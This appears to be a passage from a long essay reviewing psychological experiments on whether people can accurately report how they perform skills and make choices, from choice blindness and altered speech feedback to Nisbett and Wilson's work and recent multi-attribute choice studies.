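People also make mistakes about how bicycles are built, which is a different matter from Wilbur Wright's riders misdescribing how they turned. In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson gave people an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. In a group of 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, 44% made at least one error that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. The most common error was running the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. When people only had to choose the correct picture from four, 40% still made a mistake, so poor drawing was not the main reason for the errors.

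Lawson's experiment tests what people know about an object more than about a skill. A rider has to push the pedals, steer and balance, but the chain turns the back wheel whether or not she knows where it goes. Wright's riders were wrong about something they did with their own hands. Typing is between the two, because the layout is a fact about the keyboard, but the typist's fingers have to reach the right keys.

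The bicycle results are also partly encouraging. Only 9% of 68 cycling enthusiasts made a drawing error, as did 16% of non-experts who could look at a real bicycle while they drew. People in the first group who rated their knowledge more highly made fewer errors (the correlation was about 0.4 in magnitude). A person's confidence in her account of a familiar object is therefore some guide to its accuracy, whereas the catchers' confidence did not predict the accuracy of their accounts.

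### Learning a sequence without noticing it

Typists and catchers learned their skills years before anyone tested them, so psychologists teach people something new to find out what they know while they are learning. In 1987 Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer had people press a key beneath whichever of four lights came on. The lights came on in a repeating sequence of ten positions, and people became faster than they did when the order was random. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely impairs memory for recent events, also became faster, though they were not aware of the repetition.

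The patients' results show that people can keep a skill without being able to describe what they have learned. The results are weaker evidence that the patients were unaware of the pattern while learning it, because someone with a severe memory disorder might notice part of a pattern and forget it before the experimenter asks.

Explicit knowledge can also develop alongside the knowledge that guides the movement. In *The Relation Between Implicit and Explicit Learning*, some people learned a sequence of movements explicitly and others learned it implicitly. The researchers then hid the sequence among mostly random signals, so it was not obvious that knowing it would help. The explicit learners still benefited from it as much as the implicit learners, which suggests that they had acquired both kinds of knowledge together. A person may therefore state the sequence correctly while relying on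 implicit knowledge to perform it.

Experimenters can also ask about the wrong thing. Reed and colleagues describe a study in which people balanced on a moving platform to follow a target. One 25-second stretch of the target's movement kept recurring, and people got better at following it, apparently without noticing the repetition. Perruchet and colleagues pointed out that the target's path contained other regularities that people could more plausibly have learned. Asking about the repeated stretch could not show whether people were aware of these other regularities.

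### What a test of awareness needs

Problems like these led Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), to argue that psychologists have accepted many claims of unconscious knowledge too easily. They set four requirements for a test of awareness:

- It must be reliable, meaning that its results should not depend on factors that have no effect on the behaviour itself.
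- It must be relevant, so that it asks about the information people actually use.
- It must be immediate, taking place during the behaviour or as soon afterwards as possible.
- It must be sensitive, giving people good conditions for retrieving what they know, including the cues they have when they act.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, people choose cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Early studies appeared to show that people avoid the bad decks before they know which ones are bad. But when Maia and McClelland asked more detailed questions in 2004, people who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so the original questions had missed much of what people knew.

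Sher and Winkielman (2014) observe that studies comparing behaviour with reports are only as convincing as their measures of what people know. They also warn of perverse incentives in this research, because a poor test of awareness makes it easier to claim that people act on unconscious knowledge. A researcher who wants a striking result therefore has little reason to improve the test.

In a commentary, McLaren and colleagues agreed that research had not established that an intelligent unconscious mind makes decisions, but they worried that readers would conclude that there are no unconscious influences at all. Dunn and colleagues, for example, found that people learned a modified version of the gambling task before they could pass the stricter questioning, though the study had low statistical power. Shanks and Newell's reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, rejected the opposite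 starting point, that all decisions are unconscious. Neither side's argument requires that people can describe every movement they make.

The blank-keyboard test meets some of the four requirements better than others. It is fairly immediate, because people had just been typing and the layout had not changed. Its reliability is more doubtful, because people had only about three seconds for each letter. A slow or cautious person could leave blanks where a bolder one would guess, and these habits would not necessarily affect their typing. This could explain the missing letters, but it explains the six misplaced letters less well.

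The test's relevance depends on what typists store. If they have learned which movement goes with each letter, or how to get from one key to the next, they may have no mental map of the keyboard. They would then have to work out the positions on the page from the movements they know, and could make mistakes. Still, typing requires a finger to reach a particular place, so a question about key positions is much closer to the skill than a question about a bicycle chain is to cycling.

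The main weakness of the blank-keyboard test is that it can miss what typists know. Someone filling in a blank keyboard with a pen lacks the words and the feel of the keys that normally guide her fingers. Prompting for particular keys raised the score from 57% to 79%, so the first figure clearly understates typists' knowledge. Comparing either figure directly with their 94% typing accuracy is also misleading, because typing accuracy depends mostly on common letters, while the blank keyboard counts Q and Z as much as E and T. The 15 most common letters make up nearly nine tenths of English text, so someone who could place only those would still know where most of her keystrokes go.

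Typists therefore seem to have partial and sometimes mistaken knowledge of where the keys are. The claim in Vanderbilt's press release that "you don't know what your fingers are really doing" is too strong. The catching study gives better evidence of a gap between skill and self-report, although its last experiment had only nine catchers. They knew what they would be asked to describe, answered straight after the catch and had the correct description in front of them. An insensitive test might explain why someone says nothing, but it does not easily explain such confidence in the wrong answer.

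## Experiments that secretly alter feedback or outcomes

Reed and colleagues could film the ball's approach from a catcher's viewpoint, but they could only infer which information guided the catcher's movements. Experimenters have less to infer when they change something themselves, such as how a speaker's voice sounds or which photograph a person appears to have chosen, because they know what changed and when. They can then ask the person what happened and compare the answer with what people say on trials where they changed nothing.

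Among experiments on people, this design is the closest to concept injection, in which researchers alter a model's activations. The main difference is that concept injection adds a vector directly to the network's computation, while most of these experiments change what a person sees or hears. People can notice an altered voice just by listening, so noticing the change is not in itself evidence of introspection. What they say about their own part in what happened is better evidence.

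### Hearing the wrong vowel

In *Talkers alter vowel production in response to real-time formant perturbation* (2009), Munhall, MacDonald and colleagues had 50 people say "head" while listening to themselves through headphones. A signal processor shifted the first two formants of each vowel as they spoke, so that they heard "had". The talkers compensated by moving their formants in the opposite direction. The first formant is higher in "had" than in "head", so they lowered theirs, which brought the vowel closer to that of "hid".

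One group of talkers knew nothing about the equipment. The experimenters told a second group that their voices might sound different and that they should ignore the headphones. They explained the manipulation to a third group in detail and told them not to compensate. All three groups compensated, and the amount did not differ between groups. Anyone in the third group who thought they had followed the instruction was probably wrong. However, the experiment measured speech and not beliefs, so it tests control directly but gives only indirect evidence about what talkers can report.

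Speakers usually compensate for only part of the change. *A Preliminary Study of Individual Responses to Real-Time Pitch and Formant Perturbations* (MacDonald and Munhall, 2012) cites a study of 116 women in which the equipment raised the first formant by 200 hertz and lowered the second by 250. On average, the women shifted their own formants by 53 and 58 hertz in the opposite direction, which cancelled about a quarter of the change. Individual responses varied widely, and in some studies a few people have followed the shift.

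One possible reason is that a talker who compensated fully would feel her tongue in the wrong place, and people may differ in how much weight they give to feeling and hearing. To test this, MacDonald and Munhall altered the formants that 22 women heard in their own voices in one session and the pitch in another. Someone who relies mainly on hearing should compensate strongly both times. The women's responses in the two sessions did not correlate significantly, so a stable preference for one sense can explain only part of the variation.

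*Unconscious and Distinctive Control of Vocal Pitch and Timbre* describes an experiment in which participants also had to say what had changed. Most noticed something abnormal about their voices, but very few could tell that the formants had changed rather than the pitch, even when the shift was as large as two semitones. Yet they responded appropriately, adjusting their second formant and leaving their pitch alone. The question may have been hard partly because few people have practiced telling pitch from timbre, the quality of a voice that formants help determine.

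### A word the speaker never said

In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) replaced a whole word in what speakers heard themselves say. They gave 78 Swedish speakers a Stroop test, in which people see colour names written in other colours and must name the colour of the letters. On four of the 250 trials, speakers who said "grå" (grey) heard a recording of their own voice saying "grön" (green), or the reverse. A sound-isolating headset muffled their real voice. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

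Participants detected 32% of the exchanges when the recording started within 5 to 20 milliseconds of their own word. That figure includes people who had only a vague suspicion and people who claimed to have noticed only after the researchers explained the trick. On ordinary trials, participants answered the same question correctly 99.4% of the time, so they were evidently paying attention.

On 85% of the trials where they did not detect the exchange, participants accepted the inserted word as their own. Some answered with the word they had heard. Others corrected themselves, saying for example that they meant grey. A third group answered with the word they had actually spoken, but said in an interview afterwards that they thought they were correcting a slip. Someone who scored only the answers on the screen would have counted this group as accurate.

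Critics recalculated the detection rate as 73% by including every trial. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, replied that people who have caught one exchange start looking for more. They had dropped all trials after a participant's first detection because they wanted to know how people monitor ordinary speech. On the first altered trial, the detection rate was 38%, and half of those exchanges were badly timed. The lower figures are better evidence about people who have no reason to doubt what they hear, though 73% is a fair measure of what people can catch once they are suspicious.

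The critics also argued that the Stroop test uses up the attention people need to monitor themselves, while Lind and colleagues thought it made monitoring unusually easy because the correct answer had just been on the screen. But the choice of words probably made detection harder. "Grå" and "grön" begin with the same two consonants, so a speaker had to tell them apart mostly by the feel of a vowel and a final n. The inserted word was also the one written on the screen, and reading that word aloud is the mistake people expect to make in a Stroop test.

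Lind and colleagues conclude more broadly that speakers often have no detailed plan of what they are about to say and listen to themselves to find out what they meant. The experiment is better evidence about what speakers think they said than about what they meant to say. A participant who says "I mean grey" may remember her intention or just the colour on the screen, and the experiment gives no way to tell which.

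### Misjudging a hidden hand

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked 13 people to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed only the line, which a computer sometimes tilted to the left or right by between 2 and 10 degrees. When the line veered right, they had to move their hand left to make it look straight. They did this consistently, but when they described the direction of their hand, they greatly underestimated how far it had deviated, and nine of the 13 got the direction wrong.

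The participants might have known where their hands went but been unable to put it into words, so in a second session Fourneret and Jeannerod had them show the direction by drawing a line with their eyes closed. They again did poorly. In this they were unlike Stanley's boxer, who can act out what he cannot describe.

Later work found people more aware of altered feedback. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) had 31 people steer a cursor with a joystick, say whether the computer had made it deviate, and rate their confidence. Participants detected 67% of the deviations and wrongly reported one on 17% of normal trials. The detection rate means little by itself, because the researchers kept adjusting the angle to hold it near 71%. Reaching that level took deviations of about 20 degrees, twice the largest that Fourneret and Jeannerod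 used.

Pereira and colleagues also calculated that, at the same rate of false alarms, people would have detected 42% of the deviations if they had judged only by how far the cursor strayed. They did better than that, so they must have used some other information, perhaps the feel of their own corrections. When they missed a deviation, they were also less sure of their answer the further the cursor had strayed.

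These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because the participants judged whether the cursor had deviated, not which way their hand had gone. They also knew to look for deviations. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people doing a tracking task were aware of a 60-degree rotation but did not distinguish a 20-degree one from none, even though it changed their movements. How large a change has to be before people notice it depends on what they are doing and what they expect.

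### Reporting half of a correction

An experiment with a similar set-up shows that a report can be accurate and still leave out most of what happened. In *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task* (Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry, 2014), people slid a hidden hand towards a target on a screen. After they had practised, the computer rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise without their knowledge and kept it that way for 320 reaches. To hit the target, they had to move their hand 45 degrees clockwise of it. Numbered marks surrounded the target, and before each reach half of the 60 participants said which number they were aiming at.

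Taylor and colleagues assume that the direction of the hand is the sum of two parts. One is the aim, which the person reports, and the other is an implicit adjustment, which she does not. If we measure both clockwise from the target, then:

hand direction = reported aim + implicit adjustment

cursor error = hand direction − 45°

Subtracting each person's reported aim from the direction of their hand gives the implicit adjustment. This adjustment averaged 26.2 degrees over the last eight reaches for people who saw the cursor only at the end of each reach. If the cursor landed exactly on the target, their aim accounted for the remaining 18.8 degrees. The implicit share was larger for people who could see the cursor throughout.

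| | Cursor shown at the end of the reach | Cursor visible throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit adjustment at the end of training | 26.2° | 33.9° |
| Aim needed to complete the 45° | 18.8° | 11.1° |
| Hand's deviation when told to aim straight at the target | 21.5° | 25.8° |

Suppose a woman in the first group says she hits the target by aiming 19 degrees clockwise of it. She is right about her aim, but if her hand did only what she intended, she would miss by 26 degrees. Her explanation omits 58% of the correction. In the second group, a similar explanation would omit 75%.

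Taylor and colleagues calculated the implicit adjustment from the reports, so it can't confirm them. The last row of the table is an independent check. The researchers took away the cursor and the numbers and told everyone to aim straight at the target. People's hands still went well to one side. This also happened with participants who had never had to report an aim, so reporting did not create the implicit adjustment.

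These deviations are several degrees smaller than the implicit adjustments. Taylor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the adjustment fading during a 40-second break and over the first few reaches without feedback. The two measures correlated only modestly across people (0.36), so the sum works better for a group than for an individual.

There is some reason to trust the reported aims. They were erratic early in training, and people were more likely to change them after a miss than after a hit. When Taylor and colleagues subtracted the reported aims from the movements, they got a fairly smooth, slowly changing curve. If the reports had been unrelated to the movements, the curve would have been much more ragged.

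The implicit adjustment that people don't report can even undermine a correct strategy. *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* describes a 2006 experiment in which Mazzoni and Krakauer told people about the 45-degree rotation and how to counter it by aiming 45 degrees the other way. Their reaches were almost perfect at first, but then got steadily worse. Because the aim already cancelled the rotation, the cursor error equalled the implicit adjustment, which kept growing. A participant could therefore describe her strategy correctly and still not know why she was missing.

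Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, trained people for five consecutive days and found that the implicit part of adaptation still levelled off before taking over completely. People therefore continued to rely partly on deliberate aiming, at least over that period, and could still have had something accurate to report if asked about it.

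### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Experimenters can also alter the outcome of a decision. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but for three of the 15 pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants often failed to notice the swap and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues named this choice blindness.

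*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people noticed only 13% of the secret swaps of their choices at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations for swapped and unswapped choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity, emotionality or complexity. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the method as a way to revive the research on mistaken reasons that Nisbett and Wilson had begun.

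Other researchers have replicated the basic choice blindness effect many times, including with consumer preferences and moral decisions. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* concludes that poor memory of the original choice does not produce the effect on its own.

A more serious objection is that people may notice the swap and say nothing. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of the choices. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and asked which pairs were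 involved, they identified 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked only about 3% of the others.

Ten participants never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices, but afterwards they identified as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. If they remembered this correctly, they were playing along and knew their explanations were false, so they were not confabulating.

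The 84% figure may overstate how many swaps people noticed as they happened. Once told about the trick, a person who remembers choosing the lake and later explaining the mountain can work out that the two were swapped. But 30 of the 41 mentioned the changes before the researchers explained anything. People's pupils also widened more on swapped trials than on normal ones, even when people reported nothing. That shows some response to the mismatch at the time, though pupils might widen without the person being aware of it.

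These results don't show that Johansson's participants were also playing along, because the experiments differed. Grassi and colleagues used more swaps, showed each picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation, and didn't use the card trick. They point out that a person who sees a photograph slide across the table has good reason to believe it is the one she chose, since otherwise she would have to doubt how physical objects behave. Choice blindness therefore seems to be real under some conditions, but researchers who count every silent participant as unaware will overestimate it.

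### Explanations from a divided brain

The best-known confabulations about choices come from split-brain patients. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. After the surgery, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which usually can't speak.

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, and had him point to related pictures. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a shovel, and his right hand chose a chicken. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled speech had information about the shovel but not the snow. Gazzaniga came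 to believe that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up explanations for behaviour when it has no information about the causes.

The experimenters knew why the left hand had chosen the shovel, so P.S.'s explanation was almost certainly wrong. His case is much weaker evidence about people in general. Few people have had the operation, and researchers have studied only a small number of them closely. Those patients had lived with epilepsy for years, which may have changed how their brains were organised, and P.S. was unusual even among them because his right hemisphere understood a good deal of language. The operation had also cut the main route by which information about the snow could have reached his speaking hemisphere. The case shows what a person may say when the real reason is unavailable to them, but not how often it is unavailable to people with intact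 brains.

### Whether a missed swap discredits other reasons

Lind and colleagues, some of whom also worked on choice blindness, conclude from such findings that people can't simply rely on introspection to learn why they make their choices. One could draw the stronger conclusion that people may invent their ordinary explanations too, since these sound just like the ones they give for choices they never made.

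People can explain their real choices accurately even though these explanations resemble the ones they give after a secret swap. After a swap, someone who believes she chose the face in her hand is trying to explain a choice she didn't make, so even an honest attempt will go wrong. On an unswapped trial, she has the right face in front of her and may well remember what she liked about it. But because the explanations are similar, nobody can pick out the true ones by how confident or detailed they sound.

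The reasons people gave are more revealing. Some of Johansson's participants named features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features could not have been why they chose the other face. Others named features of the face they had originally chosen, although they were holding a different photograph. They evidently remembered something of their real choice, and a few may have noticed the swap. A remark that would fit either face, such as that she has nice eyes, could be the true reason or an invention.

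People may also miss swaps mostly when they had little reason for their original choice. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident of that choice. If two faces seem almost equally attractive, a person may have no definite reason for preferring either, and may invent a reason only because the experimenter asks for it.

To find out whether people really chose a face for its earrings, a researcher would have to remove the earrings from the photograph and see whether people choose differently. Swapping the photographs afterwards can't show this, because people have already chosen.

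## Stated reasons compared with the guesses of outside observers

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes experiments on how people explain their everyday judgments. The researchers changed one feature of a situation, measured whether it affected what people did, and asked those people what had influenced them. In several cases they also asked outsiders to guess what the influences were. The guesses resembled the participants' own explanations, which suggested to Nisbett and Wilson that the participants were guessing too.

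### Stockings, word pairs and a swinging cord

In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no, often with a worried glance. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments, and could only speculate about its cause.

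The stockings were identical, so nobody can have chosen a pair for its finer knit. But a shopper might have handled the last pair, thought it felt softer, and chosen it for that reason. Her explanation would then be right about what she was thinking but leave out what led her to think it.

In another study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs. Some pairs were meant to make particular answers to later questions more likely. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to prompt "Tide" when the researchers asked for the name of a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the share of these answers from 10% to 20% on average. The students still remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

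When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who reported an influence with their estimate of how many the pair had influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 to 2.44, so for some words nobody noticed a real influence, and for others far more students reported one than had experienced it. However, if a pair doubles the share of students who say "Tide", half of those who say it would have done so anyway, so a student who said he chose Tide because his mother bought it may well have been right.

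In the best-known example, a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Most people could not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Maier then walked past and casually set a cord moving, and people typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning about how they found the solution, and one psychology professor said instead that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

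Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before he gave them the real one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubted that even the people who correctly named the real hint had remembered using it. Those people might have picked the most likely explanation instead.

People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. In a study of 152 students, some read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, while others read the same passage without its description of the baby's messy crib. Both groups rated the passage's emotional impact about equally. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read the description predicted that it would.

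These studies can't show how often people are wrong about themselves, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes. They admitted this and added that their own predictions about what would influence people had been no better than the participants' reports.

### What outsiders could guess

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the fullest test of stated reasons against the guesses of outside observers. They asked women to read a long application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The versions differed in whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee during her interview or had been in a car accident, and in whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each of these five factors had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the application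 guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the factors, for example, that the person was physically attractive.

The researchers averaged the readers' reports, the observers' guesses and the actual effects, then calculated the correlations between the averages. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
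|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as good, at 0.98. Neither group did well on the other three qualities. The agreement about intelligence is weak evidence that readers and observers reached their answers in the same way, because people can reach a correct answer in different ways. Their similar mistakes about the other qualities are harder to explain unless both groups shared the same ideas about what makes a person likeable, sympathetic or flexible.

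Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have "little or no direct introspective access to higher order cognitive processes", meaning the processes behind judgments, choices and problem solving. On this view, people explain a response by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, using causal theories mostly shared within their culture. Their explanations will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. For example, a person who dislikes a stranger for hitting him can correctly give that reason, but an observer who saw the stranger hit him could give the same explanation.

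This conclusion is narrower than the claim that people do not know their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of their sensations, emotions, plans and focus of attention. They also wrote that their studies did not rule out that people could sometimes report their mental processes accurately. People might do better with coaching, or if an experimenter interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

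They proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it was more accurate than the report of an observer given a general description of the situation. This standard is useful even to researchers who reject the rest of the argument.

### Objections to the argument

In *Limits on perception of cognitive processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson's theory was unfalsifiable. An accurate report does not count against it, because the person may have applied a correct causal theory. Even a report more accurate than the observers' guesses need not refute it. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that a person might do better than observers by knowing private facts, such as that he has always hated back-slapping strangers, and still have no access to the process that produced his dislike.

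Smith and Miller also argued that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that participants couldn't detect. A woman who read about the spilled coffee never read the application without it, so she had nothing to compare her rating with. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, likewise pointed out that people can't remember a comparison they never made. This is a fair criticism of the question as a test of memory, but people often imply such comparisons when they explain themselves. Anyone who says she liked an applicant *because* of the applicant's academic record implies that she would have liked the applicant less without it.

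Averaging can also conceal what individual readers know about themselves. Suppose the coffee raises the applicant's likeability by one point for ten readers and has no effect on ten others, and all twenty correctly report how it affected them. The average effect is half a point. An observer who guesses half a point for everyone will match the average perfectly without knowing which ten readers the coffee affected. Each correlation in the table is based on only five pairs of averages, too few to distinguish no accuracy from moderate accuracy. Smith and Miller found that several of the original studies had used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes.

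Ericsson and Simon theorized that people can reliably report what they are attending to, and can retrieve some of it from memory for a while afterwards. If asked about something they never attended to, people have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon preferred to have people think aloud while they worked, and argued that most of the studies in the 1977 review had questioned people too late. Nisbett and Wilson had written that they often asked within seconds. Both may be right, since a shift of attention can erase short-term memory in a few seconds.

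The wording of the questions mattered too. In one of Nisbett's earlier experiments, an interviewer told people that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?", which invites speculation. Better questions can produce answers that fit more closely with what people did. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting study in which people's reasons were consistent with where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But people sorting cards usually have a rule in mind, while people choosing stockings don't deliberately follow a rule about picking from the right-hand end of the table.

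Ericsson and Simon also reinterpreted Maier's experiment. The people who didn't mention the hint had described the solution as coming in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. Perhaps the first group had used the hint too quickly to form a memory of it. That could explain why they didn't mention it, but not why people credited a weight twirling on a cord.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) blames demand characteristics, which are features of an experiment that hint at what the researcher expects or what a sensible person would say. A shopper might deny that an item's position affected her choice only because the idea sounds silly, as Nisbett and Wilson had conceded. The paper also argues that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test of whether participants have access to their own cognitive processes,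 because observers who read a description of the study may pick up the same hints and give the same answers for that reason.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, designed a test that avoids several of these problems. They compared each person's report with that person's own choices. Their five studies included 723 people who made choices and 421 who acted as observers.

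In two of the studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. People in a third study chose between real films and later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them that they would have to describe how they chose.

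The researchers then worked out how much weight each person had given each attribute. In the standard model, the value of a home is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on an attribute and each w is the weight the person gives it. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen 0.4, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 1 for size and 0 for its kitchen is worth 0.8 to her. One that scores 0.25 for size and 1 for its kitchen is worth 0.6, so she will usually choose the larger home. The probability that she chooses home A over home B is

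P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(V_A − V_B)))

where k describes how consistently she picks the home she values more. Fitting the model means finding the weights and the k that best account for her 100 choices.

People often simplify such decisions, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models with three shortcuts. A person may look at only one attribute, treat every attribute she cares about as equally important, or note which home is better on each attribute without considering by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including the standard one with no shortcuts. Only 40% of people used the standard method. Psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

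After making their choices, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had considered, and named the one they had used most. They also read descriptions of the three shortcuts and said how much each applied to them.

### How to score a person's weights

Morris and colleagues scored each person by the correlation between her reported and fitted weights. In an invented example with four attributes instead of nine, the fitted weights average 0.4 and the reported weights average 0.5.

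| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight | Fitted minus 0.4 | Reported minus 0.5 | Product of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Quiet | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decor | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.20. The squared differences add up to 0.24 for the fitted weights and 0.24 for the reported ones. The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of 0.24 × 0.24, so it is 0.20/0.24, or about 0.83.

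That correlation is high mainly because the woman is right about size. She is wrong to think quiet mattered more to her than the kitchen, since her choices show that the kitchen mattered twice as much. The correlation would also stay the same if she halved all her reported weights, because it doesn't depend on their scale. Morris and colleagues therefore also calculated the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which is 0.15 in this example. In the three studies it was 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21, on a scale from −1 to 1.

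People who used a single attribute push the average correlation up. If someone chose every home by its size, her fitted weights are 1 for size and 0 for the other eight attributes. The researchers combined the three kinds of answer according to the method that best fitted her choices, so her score depended mainly on which attribute she said she had used most. Her correlation would be 1 if she named size and about −0.13 if she named anything else. She could therefore get a perfect score just by knowing which attribute she had used most, even if her ratings suggested that she had considered several. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films.

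| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who made choices | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average weight correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without single-attribute users | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' average correlation | 0.63 | no observers | 0.32 |
| Named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Leaving out the single-attribute users lowers the averages only slightly. People might also score well just by knowing which attributes they ignored, so the researchers repeated the calculation using only each person's three most important attributes. The averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. The results for homes remain strong, but people knew less about how they chose films.

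People also named the right method two to three times as often as the one in six expected from guessing, but in every study more than half named the wrong one. They identified what they cared about more accurately than how they had combined those considerations.

These scores treat the fitted model as correct, although it is only an estimate. Morris and colleagues tested it on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them. Real people may use methods outside the six or switch methods partway through. The researchers argue that the resulting errors in the model would make people look less accurate than they are. However, they excluded about a quarter of recruits, including those who paid little attention or misunderstood the questions, so the averages describe people who took the task seriously.

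### Whether the choosers knew more than the observers

The researchers matched each observer with someone who had chosen homes or films. The observers saw all 100 pairs, learned which option the person had chosen and pressed the same button. They then answered the same questions about the chooser. Only the observers could earn a bonus for accuracy.

Observers' correlations were lower than choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. For homes, the choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' did, and for films, five times as much. Choosers were also somewhat more likely to name the right method. But observers averaged 0.63 for homes just by watching, so a correlation of that size alone would not be evidence of privileged access. Researchers who have since given language models a version of the task face the same problem.

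The choosers might have been more accurate than the observers without observing their own decisions. A woman who knows that she hates small homes can report a large weight for size from that knowledge alone. Morris and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and other characteristics. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a more direct check, asking people for their weights before they see any of the options, but Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards. If answers given beforehand had matched the choices equally well, the later reports could have come from what people already knew about their tastes.

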